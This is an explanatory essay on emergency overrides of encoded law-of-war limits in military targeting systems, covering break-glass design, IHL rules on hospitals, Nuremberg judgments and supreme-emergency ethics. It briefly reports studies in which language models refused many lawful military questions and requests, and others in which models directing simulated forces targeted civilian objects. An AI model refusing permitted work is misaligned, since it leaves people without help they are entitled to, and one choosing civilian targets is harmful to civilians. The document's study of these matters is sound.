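# Emergency Overrides of Legal Limits in Military Systems

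## What is an emergency override of encoded legal limits?

An emergency override is a command by which a person in authority temporarily lets a military system do something that its encoded legal limits forbid. Some military systems have built-in limits taken from the law of war. Targeting software may hold a list of hospitals and block any strike on them, and an armed drone may be unable to fire outside a boundary that its operators drew before launch. The idea of an override has a model in medicine, where hospital staff who find a patient's record locked can "break the glass" and open it at once, knowing that the software logs the access and that somebody may ask about it later.

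An example makes it easier to discuss whether commanders should have a similar power. Rockets are hitting a town, and a strike system has found the launcher. The system has classified the launcher's location as hospital grounds, so it will not fire. The commander has a few minutes to decide how to respond.

### The law behind the limits

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, limits how parties fight. The United Nations Charter separately governs who has the right to use force, as the British Red Cross explains in a factsheet. The town's defenders therefore owe the hospital's patients the same duties whether or not their side is the victim of aggression.

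The principle of distinction requires parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and to spare civilian objects and civilians who take no direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Even when distinction permits attacking a target, proportionality forbids the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", according to the customary rule quoted by Watchlist, a network concerned with children in armed conflict. The rule on precautions also requires attackers to take constant care and all feasible steps to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. Military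 necessity permits the measures needed to defeat the enemy, provided that IHL does not forbid them. In an emergency, people can easily overlook this condition and treat a measure as necessary because it is urgent.

Some of these principles can be encoded more accurately than others. A programmer can encode a hospital's boundary fairly faithfully, because a set of coordinates is either inside it or outside it. Whether twelve expected deaths would be excessive relative to the advantage of disabling one launcher depends on what the launcher is doing and who is in the building. A programmer can encode that judgment only by replacing it with a number chosen in advance, and that number will sometimes be wrong.

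### What an encoded limit looks like

The most familiar limit of this kind is the no-strike list. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a US Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction since replaced by a later edition, describes one in detail. Regional commands keep the list in a shared intelligence database, where each type of place has a five-digit code (43410 for hospitals). Medical facilities, both military and civilian, belong to Category I, the most sensitive group. Staff can lay the list over the map in their battle-management software, and when targets turn up during operations, they must check them against the list.

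Some entries on the list are there for reasons other than IHL. The instruction also protects places whose destruction would damage relations with coalition partners, and Category I includes facilities that support human space flight. A refusal may therefore be based on a treaty or only on a government's preference, and overriding it violates IHL only if the underlying rule comes from IHL.

A list on a screen restrains only the people who consult it. It becomes an encoded limit, in the strict sense, when the system itself checks the list and blocks the shot, as in the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed for armed robots. Other encoded limits depend on what the weapon can sense. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a weapon's "permission state", the set of actions its software may carry out without new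 human input. Each action has conditions. The weapon must be inside its geofence (a boundary set in coordinates), its navigation must be sound, its data must be up to date, and no protected site may be in the way. Another condition is a certainty threshold. For example, the software may engage only if it is more than 95 per cent confident that the object is a rocket launcher. If jamming disrupts the navigation signal, the weapon is restricted to a narrower set of actions.

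Such limits can be part of what makes a weapon lawful to use. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, include restrictions on target type, time and area among the ways people control an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, conclude that using such a weapon would be unlawful if nobody could limit its effects as that law requires. It seems to follow that a commander who switches off a limit may also be removing the basis on which lawyers approved the weapon.

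A language model's refusal is a much looser kind of limit, because it comes from training and not from a written rule. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions that US Army veterans had written as realistic examples of what soldiers need to ask. The models refused between 25.8 and 98.2 per cent of the questions. The researchers work for a company that builds military models, and the veterans picked questions likely to provoke a refusal, so these rates do not describe everyday use. They still show that a model can refuse many requests that the law allows.

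Models can also fail to refuse what the law forbids. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three models, since superseded, direct the forces of rival states in 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian objects as targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Together, the two studies suggest that a trained refusal follows the law only loosely. Overriding one would sometimes lift only a trained habit rather than a legal limit.

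### Permissive overrides and what they are not

The command in the hospital case is a permissive override, meaning a human command that lets a system do what its encoded limit forbids. Much writing on autonomous weapons uses "override" for the reverse, a command that stops a system from doing what its limits allow. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), for example, includes a scoring scheme for human control in which "override" means the ability to abort. A weapon earns full marks if a designated operator can abort at any time, half marks if the abort signal needs a channel that may be down, and none if no abort path exists. A weapon could earn full marks and still give its commander no way to fire at the launcher. The ability to abort is better called a stop override.

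Confusing the two is dangerous because their errors have different consequences. A mistaken stop leaves the launcher intact, and people in the town may die as a result, but the commander can usually reverse the order and try again. A mistaken permission kills patients, which no later command can undo. Designers therefore have reason to make stopping quick and permitting slow. Oktenli argues for this asymmetry in automatic permissions, saying that the weapon should lose a permission as soon as a condition fails and regain it only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, or after independent corroboration or fresh input from an operator. Otherwise an enemy could jam in pulses and exploit the first clean reading.

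Oktenli also considers the objection that an enemy who knows this will jam continuously and so create a sanctuary. Oktenli proposes a reduced mode in which the weapon may still navigate, track the target and relay data. This is a reasonable answer for a weapon that cannot determine its position, but it does less to protect the town, since tracking a launcher does not stop it from firing.

A permissive override also differs from a permanent change of the rule, because it departs from the rule once and leaves it in force. Under the 2015 instruction, the Secretary of Defense or the President may modify the no-strike categories themselves. After such a change, the system no longer blocks the affected strikes for anyone, and nobody has to explain an individual strike as an exception.

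Waivers are closer to an emergency override. The same instruction tells commands to estimate collateral damage from imagery no more than 90 days old, and lets the joint force commander or a formally designated representative extend this to 180 days if intelligence gives no sign of change around the target. The rule-makers decided in advance who could extend the limit, under what condition, and how far. They could do so because the 90-day limit was their own policy. An authority can waive a requirement that it made or that a superior has empowered it to waive. A military command did not make the Geneva Conventions, so it cannot waive them as it would its own policy.

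The remaining concept to distinguish from an override is a new legal interpretation, under which the law never set the limit where the code put it. IHL requires a warning before a hospital can lose its special protection. In a study of medical care in armed conflict, Chatham House (2026) observes that the treaties frame this duty in absolute terms, while some military manuals drop it for troops returning fire that comes from a medical facility. If a force adopts the manuals' reading and rewrites its software to match, the system will fire without a warning in that situation, but this is not an override because the system is following its encoded limits.

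Legal interpretations could one day reach machines very quickly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that would check each act of an AI agent, a term it extends to autonomous weapons, against the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. (The paper's "legal kill switch", which revokes an agent's authority, is a stop override.) Keeping the law current this way has clear benefits, but a convenient interpretation adopted under pressure could have the same effect as an override without leaving the record of one.

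### The parts of a break-glass design

Break-glass is a form of permissive override. The user can invoke it without waiting for approval, but must accept that its use will be recorded, limited in time and reviewed later. A design needs seven parts, and the right-hand column shows one way to fill them in for the launcher.

| Part | What it settles | For the launcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | What must be happening before the command works | Rockets are landing on the town and the system has refused to fire |
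| Authorised person | Who may give the command | The commander responsible for the strike, under a personal login |
| Scope | Which limit gives way, and for what | One weapon against one launcher; all other protected sites stay blocked |
| Warning | What the user sees before confirming | The reason for the refusal and the hospital's last known status |
| Log | What the record preserves | The time, the person, the stated reason and the sensor picture |
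| Expiry | When the limit returns | After one shot or ten minutes, whichever comes first |
| Review | Who examines the decision, and what can follow | A legal officer from outside the unit, with power to refer the case for discipline |

The warning in this table is a message to the commander, separate from the warning that IHL requires an attacker to give before a hospital can lose its protection. A system could easily display the message when nobody has given the required warning.

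An override's scope and expiry should depend on more than a time limit. Oktenli proposes that a restored permission should remain valid only while the evidence that justified it is unchanged. If the target track, the navigation solution, the software version or the governing policy changes before the shot, the permission lapses. Applied to a break-glass override, this rule would end it when a launcher drove out through the hospital gate, even with eight minutes left, and the system would have to assess the new position afresh.

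### One refusal, three situations

From the commander's seat the refusal looks the same whatever caused it. The law can stand in quite different places behind it.

Hospitals have a specific protection beyond that of ordinary civilian buildings. According to Rao and Breitegger (2025), legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a hospital loses this protection only if it is used for acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian work, and a warning has gone unheeded. Launching an attack from a hospital is such an act, according to the ICRC's *The protection of hospitals during armed conflicts*. Jourdan (2026), in *When loss of protection does not permit attack*, stresses that a hospital that has lost its specific protection still may not be attacked until it meets the definition of a military objective, because it keeps the general protection of a civilian object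 until then. Chatham House adds that usually only the part of the hospital where the harmful conduct takes place will meet that definition. The rules on proportionality and precautions apply throughout.

Suppose first that interference has shifted the system's position fix, and the launcher is actually in an empty quarry half a kilometre from the hospital. The system's refusal is then a mistake, because the law permits the strike, subject to the usual tests. The argument for an override is simplest here, because the commander would only be correcting a factual error. But the commander may also be wrong, so the override would need better evidence to justify it, such as a reading from a second sensor or a report from an observer who can see the quarry. If that evidence can reach the system in time, the system can correct its own map and no override is necessary.

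Now suppose that the code omits an exception that the law contains. This time the launcher is in the hospital grounds, at the far end of a car park. Its crew has fired from there and ignored a warning with a deadline, and a small weapon could destroy it with little expected harm to anyone in the wards. The law permits this attack too, but the programmers wrote only "never fire at a hospital". In 2015, US no-strike rules quoted the Geneva provision on warnings and let a command change the status of a protected place that had lost its protection and remove it from the list before a strike. Software that copied the list without this procedure would have left out the exception.

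Language models show a similar rigidity outside the military. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models for help in getting round rules that were illegitimate, absurd or open to a justified exception, and the models refused 75.4 per cent of the time. In a majority of cases, the models engaged with the reason the rule should not bind but still refused to help.

To override a limit that lacks a legal exception, a commander needs more than a better map reference. The commander must judge within minutes whether every legal condition for the exception has been met, and the ICRC says that in case of doubt the attacker should presume that nobody is misusing the hospital. Chatham House found it extremely difficult to identify any warnings in recent conflicts, and found none on record before attacks on medical facilities in Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen or Myanmar. Many commanders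 who believed they were supplying a missing exception would therefore probably have been wrong.

In the final case, the law does forbid the attack, either because nobody has sent a warning or because the launcher stands against the wall of a full ward and the only weapon in range would bring the building down. The system has the facts right and its code leaves nothing out, so an override would set aside the law itself. On Rao and Breitegger's reading, military necessity cannot excuse that, at least where the warning is missing. Anyone who wants an override here has to argue that saving the town justifies breaking the law, which is not necessary to justify overriding either of the mistaken refusals.

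The same override button would work in all three cases, which is a problem for the designer. The rockets are equally real in each case and the commander is equally sure, so a trigger that tests only for an emergency will allow the override every time.

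## Does the law of war allow its own suspension in an emergency?

In the case of the full ward, the commander's one remaining legal argument is that an emergency this grave suspends the rule. That argument fails under IHL. Its treaties contain a number of exceptions, some written for desperate situations, but no general clause lets a commander or a government suspend the rules because the consequences of obeying them have become too severe.

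### Kriegsraison and the Nuremberg judgments

The doctrine of Kriegsraison holds that the rules of war bind an army in ordinary fighting but stop binding it when obedience would prevent it from escaping extreme danger or winning the war. The name comes from a German maxim meaning roughly that the necessities of war come before the customs of war. The reasoning has some plausibility, because states agreed to the rules partly out of self-interest, and it is doubtful that any of them meant to lose a war rather than break a rule.

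An American military tribunal at Nuremberg rejected the doctrine that an emergency can suspend the law of war in 1948, when it tried Wilhelm List and other German generals who had commanded in the Balkans and Norway. *The Hostages Trial*, a law report of the case, quotes a 1941 order to shoot 100 prisoners or hostages for each German soldier killed and 50 for each one wounded. After partisans killed 22 soldiers near Topola in Serbia, the general in charge told List that his men were shooting about 2,000 "Communists and Jews" in reprisal. The defence replied that only 449 people had died, and the tribunal held that killing even that many was unlawful.

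List did have an emergency of sorts. The resistance was growing, and the High Command had refused his repeated requests for more troops and demanded harsher measures instead. The tribunal accepted this but held that it made no difference, because a commander must follow the rules even if the result is "the loss of a battle or even a war". The tribunal said List could lawfully have imposed curfews and registration, punished the people who attacked his troops, limited his operations or, if none of that worked, withdrawn from part or all of the country.

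Yet the same judgment acquitted another general, Lothar Rendulic, on a charge where the law allowed for necessity. Retreating from Finland into Norway in late 1944, with Russian troops behind him, Rendulic had the province of Finnmark evacuated and its houses, bridges and ports destroyed. The Russians did not pursue him in the strength he expected, and in hindsight the destruction may have served no military purpose. But the Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid the destruction of enemy property except where the necessities of war urgently require it, so the tribunal asked only whether Rendulic could honestly have judged, on what he knew at the time, that the exception applied. The rules that protected the inhabitants of Serbia contained no exception for necessity.

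The Krupp industrialists tried a broader version of the plea, arguing that the emergency in the German war economy justified plundering factories in occupied countries. The tribunal answered, in a passage reproduced in the ICRC's *United States v. Alfried Krupp et al*, that the generals and statesmen who drafted the rules knew one side must lose every war, so the rules "comprise the law for such emergency". Nothing would remain of them if each belligerent could drop them whenever it judged its own position critical. In a passage reproduced by the Mazal Library, the judges also agreed with the main Nuremberg tribunal, which had traced most of the war crimes to a Nazi idea of "total war" in which rules and treaties no longer mattered.

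These cases were easy in that mass shootings and plunder would have failed much weaker tests than the one the judges applied, and neither tribunal had to consider an officer trying to save a town. But the reasoning does not depend on how bad the acts were. A rule that lapsed whenever one side was losing would lapse in every war.

### Why human rights law is different

Human rights treaties do allow a kind of suspension, called derogation, in which a state temporarily limits some of its duties. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights permits this. Every Casualty's *The state and the right to derogate under International Human Rights Law* explains that the state must first have officially proclaimed a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows similar limits in war or another public emergency.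 Both treaties require the government to notify the other parties, through an international official, of its measures and its reasons. According to RULAC's *International human rights law*, part of an online guide to the law in armed conflicts, a state must also restrict the severity, duration and geographic reach of its measures to what the crisis strictly requires, and may not eliminate a whole right.

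Derogation under human rights treaties has much of the structure of break-glass, with a trigger, limits on scope and time, and a written account of the reasons. States could have put the same mechanism into the Geneva Conventions but did not. The most likely explanation is the one in the Krupp judgment. Human rights treaties apply mainly to how governments act in peacetime, so their drafters had to provide for the breakdown of peace, which is when IHL begins to apply.

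Derogating from human rights obligations does not relax IHL either. RULAC notes that a state's emergency measures must remain consistent with its other international obligations, including those under IHL. The European Convention permits derogation from the right to life only for deaths resulting from lawful acts of war, and IHL determines which acts of war are lawful. Even if a government proclaimed an emergency and gave every required notice, its commander would still be bound by the same rule about the hospital.

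### The plea of necessity and the nuclear weapons opinion

General international law also allows states to plead necessity. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *State responsibility* (2001), a set of articles with commentary from the UN body that codifies international law, a state may do so if breaking an obligation was the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not have seriously impaired an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation or of the international community. The plea is unavailable if the state contributed to the situation or if the obligation itself rules out necessity. A standard example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck, which lay outside its territorial waters, to burn off the oil. It offered no legal justification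 beyond the extreme danger and the failure of other methods, and no state protested.

The town under rocket fire meets several of these conditions. The commentary lists the safety of a civilian population among the interests that states have invoked, and the peril is imminent. The commander might struggle to show that the strike was the only way, since the plea fails if any lawful alternative exists, even a more expensive one. But the International Law Commission excludes the plea before these conditions are considered. Some humanitarian treaties rule out necessity expressly. Others do so by implication, because states wrote them for situations in which their essential interests would be in danger. The drafters of those treaties had already weighed military necessity when they decided how strict each rule should be, so a state cannot invoke it again to excuse a breach. The Commission also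 holds that self-defence does not excuse a breach of IHL.

Even a successful plea of necessity would not give an officer advance permission to override a legal limit. It excuses the state only while the peril lasts. The obligation stays in force, and the state may still owe compensation. Nor is the state the sole judge of whether the conditions for the plea were met.

Critics of this strict position usually cite the International Court of Justice. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a summary of the Court's reply, records that the judges unanimously agreed that any such use must comply with IHL. They split seven to seven on whether it could comply, so the President's casting vote decided the Court's answer. The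 Court held that using nuclear weapons would generally violate IHL, but that it could not say definitively whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence that put "the very survival of a State" at stake.

The judges disagreed about what they had decided. Judge Guillaume reasoned that if the law gives no answer in such a case, states remain free to act as they see fit. Judge Fleischhauer regarded self-defence and humanitarian law as principles of equal rank, and would have allowed the use of nuclear weapons as a last resort in extremely narrow circumstances. President Bedjaoui, whose vote had carried the passage, insisted that even a state fighting for its survival could not exempt itself from the basic norms of humanitarian law. Vice-President Schwebel dissented, complaining that the Court had announced it had no opinion on the supreme question of the age.

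The passage can be read in two ways. The Court may have been unsure whether every possible use of a nuclear weapon violates IHL. Its reasoning supports this reading, since the judges wrote that they lacked the elements to conclude that such use would break the rules in all circumstances. Or the Court may have been unsure whether a state about to be destroyed must obey IHL at all, and only this reading would help the commander. The critics have a fair point here, because the mention of survival is hard to explain on the narrower reading. The ICRC casebook includes a question for students on whether the Krupp judgment is compatible with the passage.

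Paragraph 42 of the International Court of Justice's *Menace ou emploi d'armes nucléaires* (1996) counts against the wider reading, because it requires force that is proportionate as self-defence to satisfy humanitarian law as well. Any remaining doubt concerns the destruction of a state, which a single launcher does not threaten. Michael Walzer's "supreme emergency", an imminent catastrophe grave enough to override the rules of war, is a concept from moral philosophy and supplies no legal exception.

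### Exceptions written into the rules

IHL contains specific exceptions, each with its own conditions. A hospital, for example, loses its protection if it is put to harmful use and a warning goes unheeded. Both conditions concern the conduct of the people using the hospital, not how badly the attacker needs the target. A commander therefore doesn't have to be under pressure to rely on the exception, and desperation doesn't remove the need to meet both conditions, unless the manuals that drop the warning requirement under fire are right.

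Article 54(5) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, comes much closer to an emergency clause and even uses the word "derogation". The article protects things that civilians need to survive, such as crops, livestock and drinking water. A state defending its own territory against invasion may depart from some of these protections if imperative military necessity requires it, but only within territory that it controls. It may burn its own wheat in front of an advancing army, even if its own people will go hungry. The invader may not use this exception. Because the drafters wrote this exception explicitly, it is difficult to read an unwritten one into the rules on hospitals.

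Belligerent reprisals look more like an override than anything else in the law of war. A reprisal is a normally unlawful act that one side commits to make the other stop its own violations. The judges in *The Hostages Trial* accepted that an occupier might shoot hostages or reprisal prisoners as a last resort, if it had issued a proclamation beforehand, if the local population had shared in the offence, and if the killings did not exceed the offence in severity. They also required a judicial finding first, unless the need for immediate action made a hearing impossible.

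That last condition is close to an emergency override for killing prisoners, and it drew criticism at once. In a foreword published by the United Nations War Crimes Commission (1949), Lord Wright pointed out that another court had avoided approving this part of the judgment, and that the essential feature of every such killing is the slaughter of innocent non-combatants. The tribunal itself had conceded that hearings in wartime might easily become a ritual. In the Geneva Conventions of 1949, states chose to ban the practice rather than improve the safeguards. The Fourth Convention forbids hostage-taking and reprisals against the civilians it protects, and Additional Protocol I later extended the ban on reprisals to civilians generally.

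Britain accepted the extension only in part. When it ratified the Protocol in 1998, it reserved a right to respond to serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures that the Protocol's articles on civilians and civilian objects would otherwise prohibit. The enemy must first have ignored a formal warning, and the decision must come from the highest level of government, so a commander with only a few minutes to act could not use the reservation. The response must also be proportionate and end when the violations end. The reservation excludes anything that the 1949 Conventions prohibit, so it would not permit an attack on a hospital that still has its protection.

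### The conditions for attacking cultural property

The law of war comes closest to an emergency override in its rules protecting museums, monuments and archives. The UK Parliament's *Cultural Property (Armed Conflicts) Act 2017* reprints the two main treaties, the Hague Convention of 1954 and its Second Protocol of 1999. Together, they set out four ways in which this protection can cease to apply.

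| Provision | Trigger | Rank required | Duration | Advance notice | Written reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1954 Convention, Article 4 (all cultural property) | Military necessity imperatively requires a waiver | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| 1954 Convention, Article 11 (special protection) | Exceptional case of unavoidable military necessity | Commander of a division or larger force | Only while the necessity continues | Reasonable time ahead, whenever circumstances permit | Yes, to the Commissioner-General for cultural property, as soon as possible |
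| 1999 Protocol, Article 6 (attacks under the Article 4 waiver) | The property's function has made it a military objective, and no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage | Commander of a battalion or larger force; a smaller one if circumstances leave no choice | Only while the trigger conditions hold | Effective warning, whenever circumstances permit | None stated |
| 1999 Protocol, Article 13 (enhanced protection) | The property's use has made it a military objective, and an attack is the only feasible way to end that use | Highest operational level of command, unless immediate self-defence prevents it | Only while the property remains a military objective | Effective warning and reasonable time to comply, unless immediate self-defence prevents it | None stated |

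Article 11 also releases a party from its duty while the enemy is violating a site's immunity, although the party should first ask the enemy to stop if it can. The waiver in Article 4 does not apply to the separate ban on reprisals against cultural property.

The original waiver in Article 4 names no rank, time limit or procedure, and an officer could interpret "imperatively requires" broadly. Under the 1999 Protocol, an officer may invoke the waiver for an attack only if the building has become a military objective, which the ordinary rules of targeting already required. For states that have joined the Protocol, the waiver therefore no longer permits attacks that would otherwise be unlawful. It instead adds requirements for a senior officer's decision and a warning to attacks that the general law would allow.

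Article 13 relaxes the procedure for urgent attacks without changing which targets are lawful. In immediate self-defence, the attacker may proceed without an order from a high-ranking commander, a warning to the opposing forces, or time for them to respond. The site must still be a military objective, attacking it must still be the only feasible way to end its military use, and the attacker must still take precautions.

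These provisions are an incomplete model for software. Only Article 11 requires a written explanation, and it gives the official who receives the explanation no power to reverse the decision. The provisions also mainly concern buildings, and the drafters did not offer the same waiver for hospitals. The ICRC points out that even one rule on cultural property, Article 53 of Additional Protocol I, contains no waiver for military necessity. That article covers a smaller group of the most important sites.

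### Who answers for an unlawful override

An officer who orders an unlawful attack is responsible for it whether or not a machine first blocked it. The block may make a prosecution easier by helping to show what the officer knew. The offence under the British act, for example, carries a maximum sentence of 30 years and requires an intentional act by someone who knows that the target is cultural property. An officer who has just dismissed a "protected site" message will have trouble denying that knowledge.

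The officer's superiors can also be liable. Section 5 of the act corresponds to Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. It makes a military commander liable for an offence by forces under their control if the commander knew or should have known that the forces were committing it or about to commit it, the offence resulted from a failure to control them properly, and the commander did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it or to refer it for investigation. In List's case, the Nuremberg judges held that an army commander cannot ordinarily deny knowledge of reports that reached his headquarters. A commander whose headquarters receives a system's override logs would therefore presumably have to read them.

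The operator who carries out the command might plead superior orders. Article 33 of the Rome Statute allows this defence for war crimes only if the operator had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An operator told that the enemy had ignored a warning might qualify even if nobody had sent one, but one who knew that the ward was full and that no warning had gone out would have a much weaker case.

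The commander's best hope is Article 31, which excludes criminal responsibility for a person who acts reasonably, and in proportion to the danger, to defend themselves or others against an imminent and unlawful use of force. Taking part in a defensive operation does not by itself qualify for this defence. Firing rockets at civilians is an unlawful use of force, but the patients are not the ones firing them. The Krupp judges drew this distinction between self-defence, which repels a wrong, and necessity, which invades somebody's right.

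Article 31 also recognises duress, including duress from circumstances beyond a person's control. The defence requires a threat of imminent death or serious injury to that person or another, a necessary and reasonable response, and no intent to cause a greater harm than the one avoided. A commander who expected forty deaths in the town and twelve in the hospital could try this defence, but it is doubtful that a court would accept it for the deliberate sacrifice of patients. The older Anglo-American rule quoted in the Krupp case usually allowed a person to take a life only to save their own or a close relative's. An acquittal would spare the commander punishment, but the attack would remain unlawful and the state would remain responsible for it.

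### The launcher again

If the launcher is in the quarry, the override corrects an error and does not suspend any law. If the commander is wrong about the quarry, the reasoning in Rendulic's case would matter. A court would ask what the commander knew and whether the judgment was honest and made after weighing the available facts. An officer who had an observer on the radio and did not ask would have a weak defense under that standard.

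In the car park case, if a warning has been given and ignored, the override uses an exception that the programmers left out. The rockets may affect how long a deadline the commander can reasonably allow, but they cannot replace the warning, at least on the stricter reading of the treaties.

An override can also relax a policy that is stricter than the law. Suppose the launcher has moved to an empty yard 300 metres from the hospital, and the force's rules of engagement (ROE), its own orders on when and how to use force, forbid any strike within 500 metres of a medical site. IHL sets no such minimum distance, so the force may waive its restriction for this strike if the attack is otherwise lawful.

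None of this changes the case of the full ward, where an override would release the weapon but the attack would still be unlawful. The commander can send people to shelters, try to intercept the rockets, call for a smaller weapon or wait for the launcher to move. Some people in the town may die in the meantime. The judges who said List should have given up territory rather than break the rules knew that obeying them could lead to serious losses, and still made no exception.

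## Should an exception for extreme emergencies be written down in advance?

A commander could accept that the law forbids the strike on the full ward and still believe that the strike would be right. Some moral philosophers would agree, if the danger were great enough. But that does not mean anyone should write an exception into a treaty, a manual or software. Once written, it may be used in cases its drafters never imagined.

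### Walzer's argument

Churchill described Britain's position in 1939 as a "supreme emergency". In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) treats the phrase as rhetoric that also contains a serious argument. He thinks the argument works only if the danger is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". He insists on both conditions because people at war tend to forget the second. Stanley Baldwin, for example, wrote in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer replies that defeat can mean anything from a minor loss of territory to the murder of millions, and that leaders say their backs are to the wall in every case.

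Walzer considers the threat of a Nazi victory horrifying enough to count as an extreme emergency. He is inclined to say the same of a threat to massacre or enslave a single nation, "though not without hesitation and worry".

Even a danger of this kind does not permit attacks on innocent people while other means of fighting and winning remain. Walzer thinks Britain had no other means for about two years after the fall of France in 1940. Bomber Command was the only force that could take the offensive against Germany, and its aircraft could fly effectively only at night, when crews could find a city even if they could not find a factory. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that managed to attack their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it.

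Nobody could know whether bombing cities would prevent a German victory, so Walzer calls the decision to bomb them a wager of a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil". A leader may make this wager only after studying the case, taking the best advice available and looking for alternatives.

Walzer also holds that the leader who wins the wager is still guilty. The people in the bombed cities never lost their rights, and killing them was wrong even if it was necessary. Walzer would have liked Churchill to explain to the British public the wrong that was done for their survival. Instead, the government denied a peerage to Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, and Walzer sees even this as a small step towards restoring the rules.

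The British case also shows how an exception can outlast its emergency. In June 1940, Bomber Command's orders forbade indiscriminate bombing. By November, crews were to aim at the centre of a city, and by early 1942 their orders named built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories, as the aiming points. In July 1942, Churchill acknowledged that Russian resistance and American help had opened other ways to win. Walzer considers the emergency over by then, but the raids on cities continued until the spring of 1945. By his figures, they killed some 300,000 Germans in all, and most of the civilians among them died when the emergency no longer justified the raids.

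### Objections and replies

The philosopher Daniel Statman uses the term "special permission" for moral leave to do what morality ordinarily forbids. Only someone who believes in firm rights needs such a permission, because a strict utilitarian would just compare the outcomes. But a believer in rights has to explain why a nation can have a permission that a person lacks. Walzer accepts that a person may not kill an innocent bystander even to survive. He doubts that the larger number of lives explains the difference, since large nations would then have greater rights than small ones. His own answer is that we can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but a world where whole peoples are massacred or enslaved is unbearable. He admits he may be unable to explain the difference without giving communities a kind of transcendence he does not believe they have.

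In *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, Lund (2011) defends Walzer against the charge of inconsistency. Lund argues that the exception is tightly limited and fits Walzer's emphasis on political community and his doubts about what abstract philosophy can settle. This shows that Walzer's views are consistent, but it will not persuade a critic who values communities only for the people in them.

Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether an enemy could invoke the same exception. If it could, every government would judge for itself whether it faced catastrophe, as the Krupp judges feared. Restricting the exception to the side with a just cause would help little, because both sides usually believe their cause is just. Walzer recommends a "wary disbelief of wartime rhetoric", which is good advice for a historian but will be hard for a cabinet that fears invasion to follow.

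Another objection is that leaders do not need the exception. Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, argues that proportionality already gives them room to act in an emergency without targeting civilians, because it allows more incidental harm when the military advantage is greater. This argument looks weak for Britain in 1941, since crews who missed by five miles could not honestly describe a ruined city as a side effect of attacking a factory. But it grows stronger as weapons become more accurate, because an attacker who can hit the factory has less reason to aim at the houses.

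### Could a field commander face a supreme emergency?

Walzer writes of "soldiers and statesmen", so his argument does not exclude commanders in the field. But a commander at a battalion headquarters, for example, can rarely tell whether the danger is grave enough or the strike is a last resort, because that requires knowing what losing this fight would do to the whole country and what other forces could do instead. Walzer also says that the rules of war are supposed to withstand "the ordinary crises of military life", and that soldiers must obey them when anything less than disaster for a political community is at stake.

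The launcher in the hospital grounds doesn't come close to meeting that standard. Forty deaths in a town would be horrific, but the country would survive. A nuclear warhead on the launcher, aimed at the capital, might change the answer, because the danger could then be grave and near enough, and one officer might be the only person able to act in time. But the officer would probably learn about the warhead from a higher headquarters, and someone there could decide.

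Commanders should also be suspicious of emergencies that their own side has created. Walzer rejects the usual defence of the bombing of Hiroshima for this reason. American leaders compared the bomb's victims with the far larger number of people likely to die in an invasion of Japan or under continued firebombing. But the United States was threatening to cause those deaths too, to force an unconditional surrender that it could have stopped demanding. On a smaller scale, a commander ordered to hold a village no matter what may see no alternative to an unlawful strike, even though the orders could be changed.

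### Warrants, absolute bans and open disobedience

Whether an act can be right is a separate question from whether an institution should provide for it. Steinhoff, in *Torture*, argues that torture is easier to justify than most philosophers admit, but he still opposes building it into an institution through warrants. Scholars have worked through this institutional problem most fully for torture. Much as in the case of the full ward, the law forbids the act absolutely, lives are at stake and somebody has to decide quickly. Their standard example is the "ticking bomb", in which interrogators have only hours to find a bomb and are holding a prisoner who knows where it is.

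The American lawyer Alan Dershowitz proposes that judges issue torture warrants. He argues that officials facing a real ticking bomb will torture the prisoner whatever the law says, so a democracy can choose only between secret torture and torture that a judge has approved on the record. Judges would reject weak requests, and officials who tortured without a warrant would have no excuse. Dershowitz therefore expects less torture under warrants than under a ban that officials quietly ignore. In *Ticking Bombs and Torture Warrants*, Kleinig replies that official approval of any kind is likely to erode the moral restraints that keep torture rare.

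In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), Henry Shue objects that the ticking-bomb story assumes that the state has the right prisoner, that the prisoner talks promptly and truthfully, and that the torture happens only once. The story also leaves out the institution needed to train interrogators in torture and keep them in practice. A state that maintains such an institution for the rare case will have it available for every other case. Shue's argument implies that a narrow exception will spread. In *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”*, Scheppele describes one way this could happen. Once people accept torture as legitimate in the imagined case, the scale and urgency of the terrorist threat push them to accept it in real cases that are less clear.

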